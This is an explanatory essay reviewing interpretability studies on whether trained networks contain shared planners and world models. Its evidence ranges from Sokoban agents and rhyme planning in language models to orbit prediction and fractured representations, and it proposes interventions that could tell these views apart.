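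Silencing a cluster of the network's units active in delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another disrupted tasks that require pointing the opposite way but barely affected the same-way versions. A few tasks whose computations resembled no other task's had their own clusters.

The motifs also helped networks learn new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks, one that involves reversing a direction and one that involves remembering a direction. They then froze its connections and trained only the input that identifies a new task requiring both skills. The network learned the new task about as fast as a network that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never practised reversal learned the new task much more slowly or failed to learn it.

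These motifs fully qualify as components, but they are neither world models nor planners. They store, classify or reverse a direction, and the tasks require no planning. A shortage of capacity does not explain the sharing, because networks nearly ten times larger, with no noise, also shared motifs. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the sharing reflects subtasks common to the tasks. However, most of their networks were trained with a penalty on large weights and high activity, so there was still some pressure to use resources economically.

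### A planner that nobody built in

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

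Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's activity at each square. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets before the agent moved. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate.

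To test whether these routes controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as its next move. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these alterations and after alterations of similar strength in random directions.

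| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This experiment edits plans without disabling whatever makes them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) came closer to disabling the planner in a network of the same design. The network's activity forms 96 grids, or channels, that match the layout of the board, and 59 of them hold planned movements. Erasing what those 59 carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

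Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds a plan. Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend a path by one square in a given direction. Walls and other obstacles add negative activity, which the same kernels pass back along the path until the path disappears and another can replace it. When two paths compete for a box, the more active one suppresses the other.

This network is a planner even in the narrow sense of search, because it represents alternative routes and its choice depends on how active each one is. It also has part of a world model, since a kernel that extends a path encodes where a move leads. But the same weights do both jobs, so the network doesn't meet Wentworth's standard, which requires a separate model that the planner can query. Activation is also a crude score for a route, because it doesn't fall as the path gets longer. The network tends to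 favor short routes only because they connect first.

The network uses the same planner on every level, including some unlike those in training. It was trained on 10 × 10 boards, but could solve a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the strength of the path-extending kernels by 1.4. However, much of this reuse comes from the architecture. The network is convolutional and recurrent, so it applies the same weights at every square and every step, and could not have stored a separate routine for each part of the board. All the levels also have the same rules and kind of goal. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

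### Shared parts in language models

Language models perform a far wider range of tasks, and many of their parts serve more than one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most to each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks process it at each position. The researchers then disabled each task's set of parts, or circuit. With one selection method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

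Disabling a shared part therefore harmed many tasks, but this is little evidence of a shared planner, because tasks can depend on the same part without sharing a method. The circuits overlapped mainly because they contained the same MLP blocks, and the few attention heads they shared in the model studied most closely had general-purpose roles. At the level of single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's other examples.

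Finer interventions give mixed results. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling the components for facts about countries barely affected most other tasks, while disabling those for changing verb forms reduced accuracy on every task, to as low as 62–73%. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between a symbolic task and its ordinary-language version. Both tasks end in a yes or no, so the shared part might weigh the evidence or only produce the answer.

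The most general shared part reported so far is a workspace that Anthropic researchers describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It holds concepts that the model can put into words. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude could still converse normally when the workspace was blocked, but it lost its higher-order cognitive functions. In an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place the workspace in a band of intermediate layers. The workspace resembles a working memory that a planner or world model could use, but it is neither of these itself.

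Most evidence of planning comes from rhyming verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhyme words before it begins a line, then writes the line to lead to one of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". The paper found such plans in the Qwen-3 family, and the ability increased with model size. In rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

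A probe can find a plan that the model never uses. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the previous line in all three model families they tested. But when they replaced that activity, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. The other models continued to rely on the earlier rhyme word itself. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect.

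The most relevant result on reuse comes from *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares rhyming with question answering. Changing the planned rhyme or the planned answer changed the text that led up to it, even in small models. But the rhyming circuit was specific to rhyming, and question answering used circuits of a similar shape that differed in detail. These models may therefore contain several small planners rather than one that every task uses.

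### Accurate predictions without one law

A network can also predict its environment very well without applying a single model of it to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

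m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's answers gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

The design of the task may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so representing it would do little to help a network that only predicts positions. This doesn't explain why distance was missing too.

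Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to the board game Othello. They assigned random labels to board positions, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different sequences of moves leading to the same board received the same label. A transformer pretrained to predict legal moves scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as one with no previous training. It was worse than the network with no previous training at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. The researchers also trained some networks to reconstruct the board, and the networks often produced incorrect boards that had the same legal moves as the real one. Like a value-equivalent model, such a network keeps the information needed for its original task and loses much of the rest.

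### Many rules for one idea

Other researchers have found that an Othello network trained only on sequences of moves represents the state of the board, which makes it possible to predict what a move will do. But the network works out the board using many local rules, one of which applies only when a player has just taken square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. So the network has a world model but no compact routine for updating it. Studies of arithmetic have found something similar. Lindsey and colleagues found that, to add 36 and 59, Claude relies partly on a rule that roughly 40 plus roughly 50 is about 92.

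In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that such findings reflect a general tendency of standard training to produce fractured and entangled representations. A fractured representation has several separate mechanisms for one idea, and in an entangled one, mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. For instance, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 10 animals when given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but correct answers alone can't show whether it had one method of counting or just more working methods than GPT-3.

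The main experiment compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first network's output, starting from random weights and using the same architecture. The bred network represents the skull's symmetry in its early layers and uses it for both halves, and changing one of its weights can open or close the mouth. The trained network computes the two halves separately until the last layer, and changing one of its weights usually distorts the picture.

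This is direct evidence that gradient descent can fail to find a solution with more reuse even when the architecture can represent it. It is weak evidence about general policies, because each network produces one image and has no second task to share anything with. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once. The cause may also be training towards a fixed target rather than gradient descent itself, because an evolutionary method that aimed directly at Picbreeder images also produced bloated networks.

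Some trained networks have compact mechanisms. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that one direction of activity in GPT-2 models controls whether verbs agree with singular or plural subjects. Reversing it swaps singular and plural throughout the text the model writes. The same mechanism is used in many sentences, but it is neither a world model nor a planner.

### A model made of shallow circuits

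A rival hypothesis from 2026 extends the picture of many narrow rules to whole language models. On this view, a model is a huge collection of shallow circuits, each doing only a few steps of work. The circuits can use one another's outputs and correct one another's errors. They also share neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so a network can hold more circuits than neurons. Such a model could be very capable without a planner. The hypothesis fits the impression that models often try one strategy after another and rarely use the details of a failure to devise a new one.

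An openly speculative estimate puts the number of circuits in a trillion-parameter model at less than a quadrillion. The model's storage capacity suggests a much lower limit if the circuits are independent. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the model holds 3.6 trillion bits, or less than 0.004 bits for each of a quadrillion circuits. If each circuit needs 1,000 bits of its own, only 3.6 billion fit. The model could hold close to a quadrillion circuits only if they were built almost entirely from small, shared parts.

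The counting argument against lookup tables does not apply to the hypothesis, because circuits can be composed. Chaining any three of 3.6 billion circuits gives about 5 × 10²⁸ combinations, far more than a table of the same size could list. Something still has to select a useful chain, and under the hypothesis this is another shallow process that examines many features of the problem in parallel.

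Critics have questioned how much the circuits can pass to one another, because a written token carries only about ten bits, which seems too little for a search that must keep track of a complicated situation. Attention carries far more, since it lets the model use internal results from earlier positions in the text, as long as they come from lower layers. A chain of such transfers can be no longer than the number of layers, or roughly 100 steps.

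Written reasoning removes that limit, so simple mechanisms could produce each thought while the sequence of thoughts carries out a search. Supporters of the hypothesis concede they haven't worked out what this implies. A more basic objection is that shallow circuits can implement almost anything when combined. If each circuit were a single logic gate, an ordinary planning program would also count as a collection of shallow circuits.

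Language-model agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* proposes that a model succeeds only at tasks sufficiently similar to some in its training data, so it should play standard chess far better than chess with altered rules. The theory makes an exception for rare tasks that break down into common ones, and a long software project may consist of many familiar steps. An agent that chooses and orders those steps well for a wide range of new projects is already planning in Wentworth's broad sense, but its success doesn't show whether a single component chooses the steps.

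### Interventions that could separate the two views

Even close observation of a network's activity may not show whether it uses a shared planner or many separate circuits. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) describes two tiny networks that produce exactly the same activity from the same starting point but differ in one connection, so a disturbance to one unit spreads to the other in only one of the networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point about fractured representations, which can match unified ones on every observation but still respond differently to an intervention.

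Disabling parts of a network also can't show that it has a shared planner, because damage to a circuit that reads the question or formats the answer would harm many tasks too. For a route-finding network, a better test is to close one road in the suspected map. A researcher could use ten of the city's 1,000 destinations to find a change to the network's activity that makes it treat the road as closed, then apply the same change for the other 990. If the network has one map and one planner, every route that used the road should switch to a sensible detour, and the rest should stay the same. If it has separate circuits for different destinations, many routes should still use the closed road or fail.

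To isolate the planner, the researcher would leave the map unchanged and alter how the network compares routes, for example by making it prefer routes with fewer turns over shorter ones. A shared planner should apply the new preference to every destination, and to other maps given to the network as input. The equivalent test in a language model is to alter the part that plans rhymes and see whether planning in question answering or programming changes in the same way. The differences between circuits in *What's the plan?* suggest that at least planning in question answering would not change in the same way.
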